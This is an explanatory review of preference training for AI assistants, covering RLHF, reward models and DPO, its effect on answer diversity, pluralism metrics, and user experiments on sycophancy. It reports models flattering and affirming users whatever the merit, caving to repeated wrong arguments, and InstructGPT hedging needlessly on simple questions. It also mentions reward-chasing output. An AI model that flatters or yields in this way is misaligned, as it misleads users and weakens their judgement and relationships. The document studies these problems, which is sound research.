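# User preference and the diversity of answers in AI assistants trained on human choices

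## How assistants learn from people's choices

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's choices. A person reads two or more answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people pick. This method did much to turn language models into products that the general public could use. But if people tend to pick answers that agree with them or resemble what they have read before, training may carry those preferences into the answers everyone else receives and make them less varied.

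Each assistant is built on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by randomly drawing one token after another according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers each time it is asked. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. In preference training, which comes later, developers train the model further on human (or model) judgements of which answer is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

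### One question through the process

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference training and other later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

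In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55 percent of people prefer raising the minimum wage, 20 percent expanding access to education and job training, 15 percent introducing a universal basic income, and 10 percent cutting taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. A base model prompted with the same question may give any of these four answers, or may continue the text as if it were part of an exam paper.

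Developers first train the base model on examples of how an assistant answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI then used, with small changes, for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a base model, to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. They called the finished model InstructGPT.

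After this first step, a model can write several answers to the income question. The InstructGPT researchers had their model write between four and nine answers to each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage yielded many more comparisons. Developers ask for comparisons rather than scores because people find scores hard to give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early use of the method on language models, found that people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

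Suppose a rater sees two candidate answers to the income question, one for a higher minimum wage and one for job training, and picks the first. The dataset gains one line containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. As Lambert points out in a chapter on preference data, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and it may still be incorrect. If every candidate answer had recommended a higher minimum wage, the rater could still have chosen among phrasings, but no comparison would have favoured job training.

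Nobody can ask a person about every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If people in the imagined survey had to choose between only the minimum wage and job training, and split 55 to 20, the minimum wage would win 55 of every 75 comparisons, or 73 percent. The reward difference that produces 73 percent is the natural logarithm of 55/20, about 1.01.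 The job-training and minimum-wage answers could therefore score 0 and 1.01, or 5 and 6.01, since only the difference affects the probability. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models, which give each answer a single score, on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models were only slightly less accurate for new contractors, predicting about 70 percent of their choices, against 72 percent for contractors in the training set. But most of the prompts asked for writing, ideas or facts, and raters probably disagree less about those than about income inequality.

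In the last step, developers train the assistant using the reward model's scores. The assistant, called the "policy" in the literature, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the raters' preferences affected the model at this stage only through the reward model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

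### The objective

A model that chases the score alone can end up writing text that scores well and makes no sense, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the starting point, which is usually the model as it stood after imitating the sample answers. The full objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

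The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the model in training, π, gives to prompts x. It pushes probability towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second term, the KL penalty, is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, π₀. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, so it is zero if the model hasn't changed.

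Suppose the starting model recommended each of the four inequality policies a quarter of the time. If training moved it to the survey's proportions, the divergence would be 0.22. If training made it recommend the minimum wage every time, the divergence would be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The divergence is multiplied by the weight β to give a penalty in points of reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, even when moving away would raise its score. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, the penalty for always recommending the minimum wage is 0.14 points.

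Researchers disagree about how this penalty affects the diversity of answers. Ziegler and colleagues describe it partly as an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) likewise credit it with keeping a model's output diverse and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Slocum and colleagues blame the same term for models' loss of diversity and for giving majority preferences too much weight. Both descriptions can hold at different values of β, because any penalty restrains the model more than none, but a light one may restrain it very little.

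Rafailov and colleagues also found a simpler way to train toward this objective, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They started from an exact formula for the model that best satisfies the objective under a given reward function. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the constant drops out. Developers can then put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust them to fit the raters' choices. Each update raises the probability of a chosen answer and lowers that of a rejected one, most strongly where the model had the pair in the wrong order. In theory DPO has the same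 objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains is implicit in the comparison with the starting model.

Developers now use preference training alongside other methods. Lambert divides current practice into imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The last of these takes a growing share of computing power. Several recent recipes also train specialist models and then distil them into one. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Lambert says preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. An automatic checker can mark a proof but not an essay on the minimum wage, so developers still need a person or a model to judge answers of that sort.

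### Where the approval comes from

Paid raters supplied the original data, and Lambert reports that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular models. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons were labeled by only one of them, to save money. The researchers also influenced the choices by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

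Ordinary users also judge answers. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. On Arena, a public comparison site, visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models or declare a tie. Many services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Companies may use these judgments for training or only to evaluate their models, and outsiders often cannot tell which. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), however, describes training on a similar signal, a heart emoji that users could attach to an answer. The researchers chose the heart because it was unambiguous, common enough overall, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users came back.

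Signals from ordinary use, such as a thumbs-up, have faults that paid comparisons avoid. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial service, describes predictors of whether a user would press thumbs-up or carry on talking. In a small study the predictors largely agreed with the reward model built from comparisons, but the developers judged them unfit to train on directly. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and flattery, and this biased the predictor towards sycophancy (affirming a user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted). The developers kept the predictors only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

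The third source is other models. A developer uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better, then trains the assistant on those judgements, which cost far less than a contractor's. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and model judgements behind the latest assistants. If the judging model went through preference training, human taste may still influence the assistant indirectly.

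These sources differ in who rates the answers. A contractor usually rates an answer to a stranger's prompt, while a user with a thumbs-up button rates an answer to their own, often after telling the assistant what they think. Flattery can influence the user's rating more easily. Because of sycophancy, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers.

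### What a choice may express

In the imagined survey, 45 percent of people prefer something other than a minimum wage. A process that rewards the answer most people choose may do nothing to preserve the other three. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the standard pipeline for committing to a single average preference chosen by the developer.

Sometimes a developer should want this narrowing. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model ought to know about it, but ought not to assert it in half of its answers. Whether the narrowing does harm depends a good deal on why people chose as they did. A rater who picks the minimum-wage answer could have had any of several reasons, and the dataset records the same choice for all of them. The answer may have explained its policy more clearly and dealt better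 with the question (usefulness), the rater may have already supported a higher minimum wage (agreement), or the answer may have been easy to take in because it resembled many others the rater had read (familiarity).

It can also be hard to tell afterwards why people preferred an answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and it learned mostly to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for the posts and 98 percent for the articles. Raters nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. The researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they had wanted and what the raters had checked, since copying is quick to verify. Yet the copied summaries were also accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, far more often than those of the models that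 paraphrased. The raters may have preferred copied summaries because they were easy to check or because they were accurate. Finding out would require an experiment that varies one quality of the answers while holding the others constant.

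## What it means for answers to be varied

An assistant's answers can vary in one respect and stay uniform in another. In a hypothetical survey on income inequality from Slocum and colleagues, 55 percent of respondents chose the minimum wage, 20 percent job training, 15 percent a basic income and 10 percent tax cuts. How a varied assistant should answer the survey's question depends on the kind of variety meant.

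### Kinds of variety

Sample diversity is how much a model's answers differ when people give it the same prompt repeatedly. An assistant that recommended the minimum wage in all 100 answers would have none, apart from differences in wording, while one that recommended each policy 25 times would have a lot. Because sample diversity only compares the answers with one another, an assistant could also raise it by recommending policies that nobody in the survey supports.

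In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models. If one company's assistant always recommended the minimum wage and another's always recommended job training, neither would have any sample diversity, but a person who consulted both would hear two views. If both assistants instead picked at random among the four policies, each would have high sample diversity, but their combined answers would be no more varied than either one's alone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports diversity at three scales borrowed from ecology: within each model, between the models' average answers, and across all answers combined.

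*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism that address whether answers reflect what people think. Sample diversity and similarity between models do not measure this.

Overton pluralism means that one answer sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. On the income question, one answer would have to present all four policies if 10 percent counts as a significant swath. The definition gives no threshold, and a low one risks false balance, where an answer presents a weak position as a serious rival to a strong one. Sorensen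 and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

Distributional pluralism means that, over many samples, a model gives views in the same proportions as a stated population holds them. If a hundred people asked the income question, about 55 would get a case for the minimum wage and about 10 a case for tax cuts. A researcher would want this from a model that simulates survey respondents. It is less clear that a person who asks once would want it, since they would get one policy chosen at random.

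Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. For example, an assistant would have to explain how a trade unionist would reduce inequality, and then how a free-market economist would, without substituting the policy it would otherwise recommend. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can turn into stereotypes.

One model may be unable to satisfy all of these definitions. An assistant that always lists all four policies cannot recommend the minimum wage alone 55 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this tension between Overton and distributional pluralism and argue that each suits different uses.

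### Whose views count

The survey's percentages must describe a specific group of people, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that any claim of pluralism must specify both the behaviour it concerns and the people whose views are the reference. Of the 70 works they collected, including some from neighbouring fields, 29 met their requirement to state a form of pluralism and have a reference group backed by real human data.

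A model can also match a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size choosing between two options, with 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other preferring option A. A model that swapped the two groups' views would be wrong about each by 60 percentage points but would still correctly predict an even split overall.

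### Hard cases

Suppose people ask an assistant whether to raise the minimum wage, and it always gives the same answer, presenting the case for and the case against. If those are the reasonable views, the assistant has Overton pluralism but no sample diversity. That may be ideal for a voter who wants to hear both sides, but a teacher would be less happy if thirty students asked for an essay outline and all got the same one.

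An assistant that agrees with everyone has nearly the opposite pattern. Suppose each person in the survey tells the assistant which policy they favour, and it endorses that policy. Across all the conversations, it endorses the four policies in exactly the survey's proportions, yet nobody hears a view other than their own. This isn't distributional pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it, although the pooled answers alone might suggest that it is. They hold the prompt fixed, and everyone who mentions favouring the minimum wage gets the same endorsement. It isn't steerable pluralism either, since the users stated an opinion and did not ask for an answer from that perspective. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate personalisation from pluralism, because a system that predicts one user's preferences accurately may still fail to represent disagreement in the population.

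Answers can also differ in wording but hardly at all in substance. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In both stories they print, the doctor is called Amelia and is caring for her father. The stories share few words, but they would give little choice to a reader who wanted different stories.

When a question has one right answer, a model can vary its answer only by sometimes being wrong. Distributional pluralism would require a model to repeat a population's mistakes as often as the population makes them, unless developers limited it to reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this limit as a possible safeguard against harmful opinions. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types by what counts as a meaningful difference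 between answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has only one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can be answered with any of them. A model asked how many divisors 196 has may vary its method but should always arrive at nine. For creative writing, the meaningful differences are in elements such as plot and genre. For advice and opinions, which would include the income question, they are in the views expressed.

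For reasoning problems, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure called effective entropy that counts only correct solutions. Ordinary entropy is higher the more evenly a model spreads probability over many outputs, even if those outputs are wrong. Effective entropy avoids this, but it depends on how often the model is right as well as how much its correct solutions differ, so a higher value does not by itself show that the model has found more methods.

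### How researchers measure variety

Embedding similarity is the most common automatic measure of sample diversity in this literature. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers then treat the lists as vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts and, for each model and prompt, averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of answers.

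This method can rate answers as similar even when their ideas differ, because answers to one prompt share a topic and a style. Schaeffer and colleagues, using Jiang and colleagues' data, found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. For answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median was between 0.70 and 0.72. A score of 0.7 can therefore come from two distinct ideas, and researchers dispute what score would show that models have converged.

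Jain and colleagues compared several measures with human judgement. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or the same. Correlation with the majority's judgements was 0.63 for a measure based on shared vocabulary and 0.78 for embedding distance. It was 0.90 to 0.94 for language models that had been told what counts as a difference for each type of task. On questions with a single correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance fell to 0.43, probably because rewording changes an embedding even when the answer stays the same. The 0.43 figure is based on only 15 pairs.

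Another approach is to sort answers by idea and compute the effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of exactly 4. The survey's shares give an entropy of about 1.17 and an effective number of 3.2, so they are about as diverse as 3.2 equally common answers. An assistant that recommended the minimum wage 99 percent of the time and split the rest equally among the other ideas would score 1.07. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to factual claims. They break each answer into claims and group claims that imply each other. They prefer the effective number to entropy because twice the effective number means twice the diversity. They also correct for sample size, because rare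 claims turn up only in large samples and a varied model can therefore look less varied than it is when samples are equal.

The effective number depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers, but 132 of them offered several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. A value near 2 can come from two equally common ideas or, as here, from one dominant idea and many rare ones.

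Measuring variety also requires deciding when two answers express the same idea. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, asked 12 language models to count the distinct opinions in paragraphs that sometimes stated one opinion in several ways. The best model gave the exact count 36 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people. On the paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5 percent of the models' answers were too high, apparently often because the models mistook new wording for a new opinion. An automatic count of ideas may therefore overstate variety.

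Coverage is the share of human answers that a model's answers come close to. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, illustrate it with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its answers come close to three of the four human ones, so coverage is 3/4. Two of its three answers fall within the human range, so it gets a second score of 2/3. Researchers need the second score because a model could otherwise raise its coverage by giving many answers of any kind. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a fresh sample of people covered only about 89 percent of the original human answers, so 100 percent is not the right standard for a model.

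Overton pluralism concerns how many viewpoints a single answer covers. The benchmark used in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) groups people by opinion, and a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each person. A group counts as covered if its average score exceeds 4. The original version measures whether a person would feel represented, while a modified version measures whether the answer includes the person's perspective. For example, a supporter of tax cuts might not feel represented by an answer that lists that view among four.

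Coverage ignores how often each view appears. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, found that some models came close to covering the full range of points in human book reviews but made the rarer ones too seldom. To detect this they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P and Q, through their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

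KL is the divergence used in the training penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Five imaginary assistants, each recommending one policy per answer, show how the measures differ on the income question:

| Minimum wage / training / basic income / tax cuts (%) | Effective number | Policies covered over many samples | Divergence from the survey |
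|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 1 of 4 | 0.27 |
| 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | 3.2 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 10 / 15 / 20 / 55 | 3.2 | 4 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 4.0 | 4 of 4 | 0.08 |
| 55 / 20 / 25 / 0 | 2.7 | 3 of 4 | 0.06 |

The assistant that matches the survey and the one that reverses it have the same effective number and coverage. The divergence differs between those two, but it is lower for the assistant that never recommends tax cuts than for the one that recommends all four policies equally. Wu and Bodhwani make the same criticism with a smaller example, and they advise researchers to report missing minority answers alongside the overall divergence.

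An assistant that lists all four policies in every answer does not fit into the table. Its effective number is 1 if researchers count whole answers and 4 if they count policies. Its divergence from the survey is undefined until someone makes it choose a single policy, and the result depends on how they do so. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options, the answers it gives when sampled, and the percentages it reports when asked are separate quantities that researchers should not use interchangeably.

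## Whether users prefer answers that agree with them

Since 2025, several research groups have run experiments to separate agreement from other reasons people may prefer an answer. They instruct one language model in different ways to support or question the user, then compare how people rate the resulting assistants. In most of these experiments, people liked an assistant that took their side better than one that argued against them. The results are more mixed when the supportive assistant is compared with a neutral or mildly supportive one. That comparison matters more for the variety of views in an answer, because an assistant can describe other people's views without opposing the user.

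### Agreement or criticism

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people each read one of four posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge whether the writer of a post behaved badly. The forum had ruled against all four writers, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

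In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the supportive answers about 9 percent higher, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also trusted the supportive model more, by 6 to 9 percent depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. After the live conversations, the supported group rated their own behaviour 25 percent more in the right than the criticised group did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet both groups described their model as objective or fair about equally often, so many people apparently did not notice that the supportive model was biased in their favour.

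*Science* published a later version of the work in 2026. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that appears to describe that version, reports that the study had more than 2,400 participants and found the same preference for the agreeable models.

Neither of the two experiments in the 2025 version included a neutral answer, so some of the 9 percent gap may come from users' dislike of being told that their conduct is morally unacceptable. The supportive assistant was realistic, however, because Cheng and colleagues checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. They also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

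In a 2026 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart compared supportive and critical chatbots with an ordinary one. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the design. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

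Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Still, users rated the validating chatbot higher for enjoyment and the challenging one higher for teaching them something, so the chatbot that came out ahead would have depended on which question a developer asked.

### Agreement or several perspectives

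Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared three assistants built from GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The neutral assistant's approach resembles Overton pluralism, although several perspectives need not cover the whole range of reasonable views. GPT-4o leans towards affirmation even without instructions, so the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's answers.

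In one of their five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation with each assistant, without knowing which was which. They then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to, and 273 of them (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic assistant. The reported test statistic implies that one of the other two assistants, neutral and challenging, got 25.0 percent and the other 20.4 percent, but not which got more. Neither the topic nor the order in which people met the assistants made a detectable difference.

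Under the Bradley-Terry model, these shares imply that the sycophantic assistant would win 69 percent of two-way comparisons with the more popular of its two rivals and 73 percent with the less popular. The model assumes that removing one assistant would leave the ratio of votes between the other two unchanged. The preference is fairly strong, but 45 percent of people chose an assistant that was not meant to affirm them.

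People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often cited objective advice. An earlier study in the series, with 391 people, had a similar result. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations above the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 above it for making them feel valued. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

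These ratings seem to conflict with what people said they wanted. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people how important different kinds of support would be, those asked about an AI system put much less weight on emotional support and validation than those asked about a friend or relative. The two groups put about equal weight on information. An assistant designed from these stated wishes might have looked more like the neutral one, which most people in the choice study did not choose.

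### Three weeks of use

A preference formed in one conversation might fade once the novelty wears off. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, to one of the three assistants or to a group that used none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, picking topics from a list of 16 situations in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these situations because uncritical support could do harm in them.

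The preference lasted throughout the three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those with either alternative, found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew faster than in the neutral group, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other ratings, such as mood after a session, stayed flat or fell slightly.

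The sycophantic assistant also affected how people felt about others. The gap between how inclined its users were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Its users were also less satisfied with their social interactions outside the study (5.51 points against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. The differences in advice-seeking and satisfaction are both small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. The groups did not detectably differ in intellectual humility or in how understood they felt by other humans.

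Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the assistant raised the standard of comparison. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrowing accounted for 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, which comes from random assignment. They also tested whether the sycophantic assistant made people think worse of those they had quarrelled with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

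After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants in a study of 592 people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem they had discussed. They also felt less need to discuss it further. If such effects persist, agreeable answers could reduce the range of views people hear from each other as well as from the assistant, but the study did not measure this.

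### How much agreement people want

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that more agreement did not earn higher ratings, as it should if people simply liked agreement. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to create four assistants. One had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, the assistant with no special instructions picked the answer matching the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if that view had no effect.

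Naveed and Fain also tested how well the assistants kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. The accuracy-first assistant ended with 82 percent of answers correct, the default with 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic one with 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic one with 9 percent. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well.

They then had 200 people each discuss three proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the assistants. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first assistant below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they rated the sycophantic assistants no higher than the default, and estimated satisfaction with them was slightly lower. With only about 50 people per assistant, the experiment could have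 missed a quarter-point benefit from extra flattery.

People changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of the discussions, with no clear difference between assistants. Their confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 4 percent with the default. Losing confidence may be useful to someone thinking about a policy, but it is also uncomfortable, which might explain some of the lower ratings. In a separate experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise two emails after feedback. People using the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those using the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final drafts.

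In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) found that strong flattery can lower ratings. With help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, they prepared answers to descriptions of personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly affirming, sycophantic and effusively flattering. About 1,000 people gave valid ratings, half for personal conflicts and half for workplace conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical answers to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the answers became sycophantic. The fall was most visible for workplace conflicts and for disagreements about tasks. Perceived warmth generally peaked at mild affirmation, except in personal relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most flattering answers.

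This is consistent with Naveed and Fain's result if default assistants are already supportive enough to be near the peak, but it is harder to reconcile with the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which most people chose the sycophantic assistant over the neutral one. One explanation is that Yu and Rau's participants judged answers to conflicts described to them, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants brought their own, and a person may see flattery more clearly when someone else receives it. Yu and Rau's higher levels also contained lavish praise, while Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant supported people's views under the same tone instructions as the other assistants. Yu and Rau also did not ask which assistant people would want to keep talking to, and a person may prefer to talk to one assistant while considering another more competent.

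### Warning users about agreement

Users may like a sycophantic assistant partly because they mistake its agreement for an independent judgement. If so, a warning should reduce its appeal. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second read only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read both statements and that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

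Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the intention to return, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not measurably change how understood or cared for people felt. This suggests that sycophantic answers keep most of their appeal after a general warning about the bias. A specific warning that the last answer had ignored the other person's side might work better. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so it cannot show whether warned users would still prefer the sycophantic one.

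None of the warning banners reliably changed whether people thought they were in the right or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Warnings may still affect judgement, because the data could not rule out a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had decided in advance that a change of 0.15 would matter.

### What the experiments isolate

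Answers that agree with users usually have other qualities that people like. They tend to be warmer and easier to read than critical answers, and they do not require the reader to reconsider anything. The experiments differ in which of these qualities they control for.

| Experiment | Alternative to the agreeable assistant | Whose problem | Control for tone | How people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
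| Cheng and colleagues, written replies | Reply saying the user was wrong | A stranger's | Each reply in two styles | Rated one reply |
| Cheng and colleagues, live | Assistant told to treat the user's actions as unjustified | Their own | None separate from agreement | Rated one assistant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Neutral; challenging | Their own | Same tone instructions | Tried three, chose one |
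| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Challenging; default | Their own | Unclear | Rated one assistant |
| Naveed and Fain, discussions | Accuracy-first; default | Their own opinions on set topics | None | Rated one assistant |
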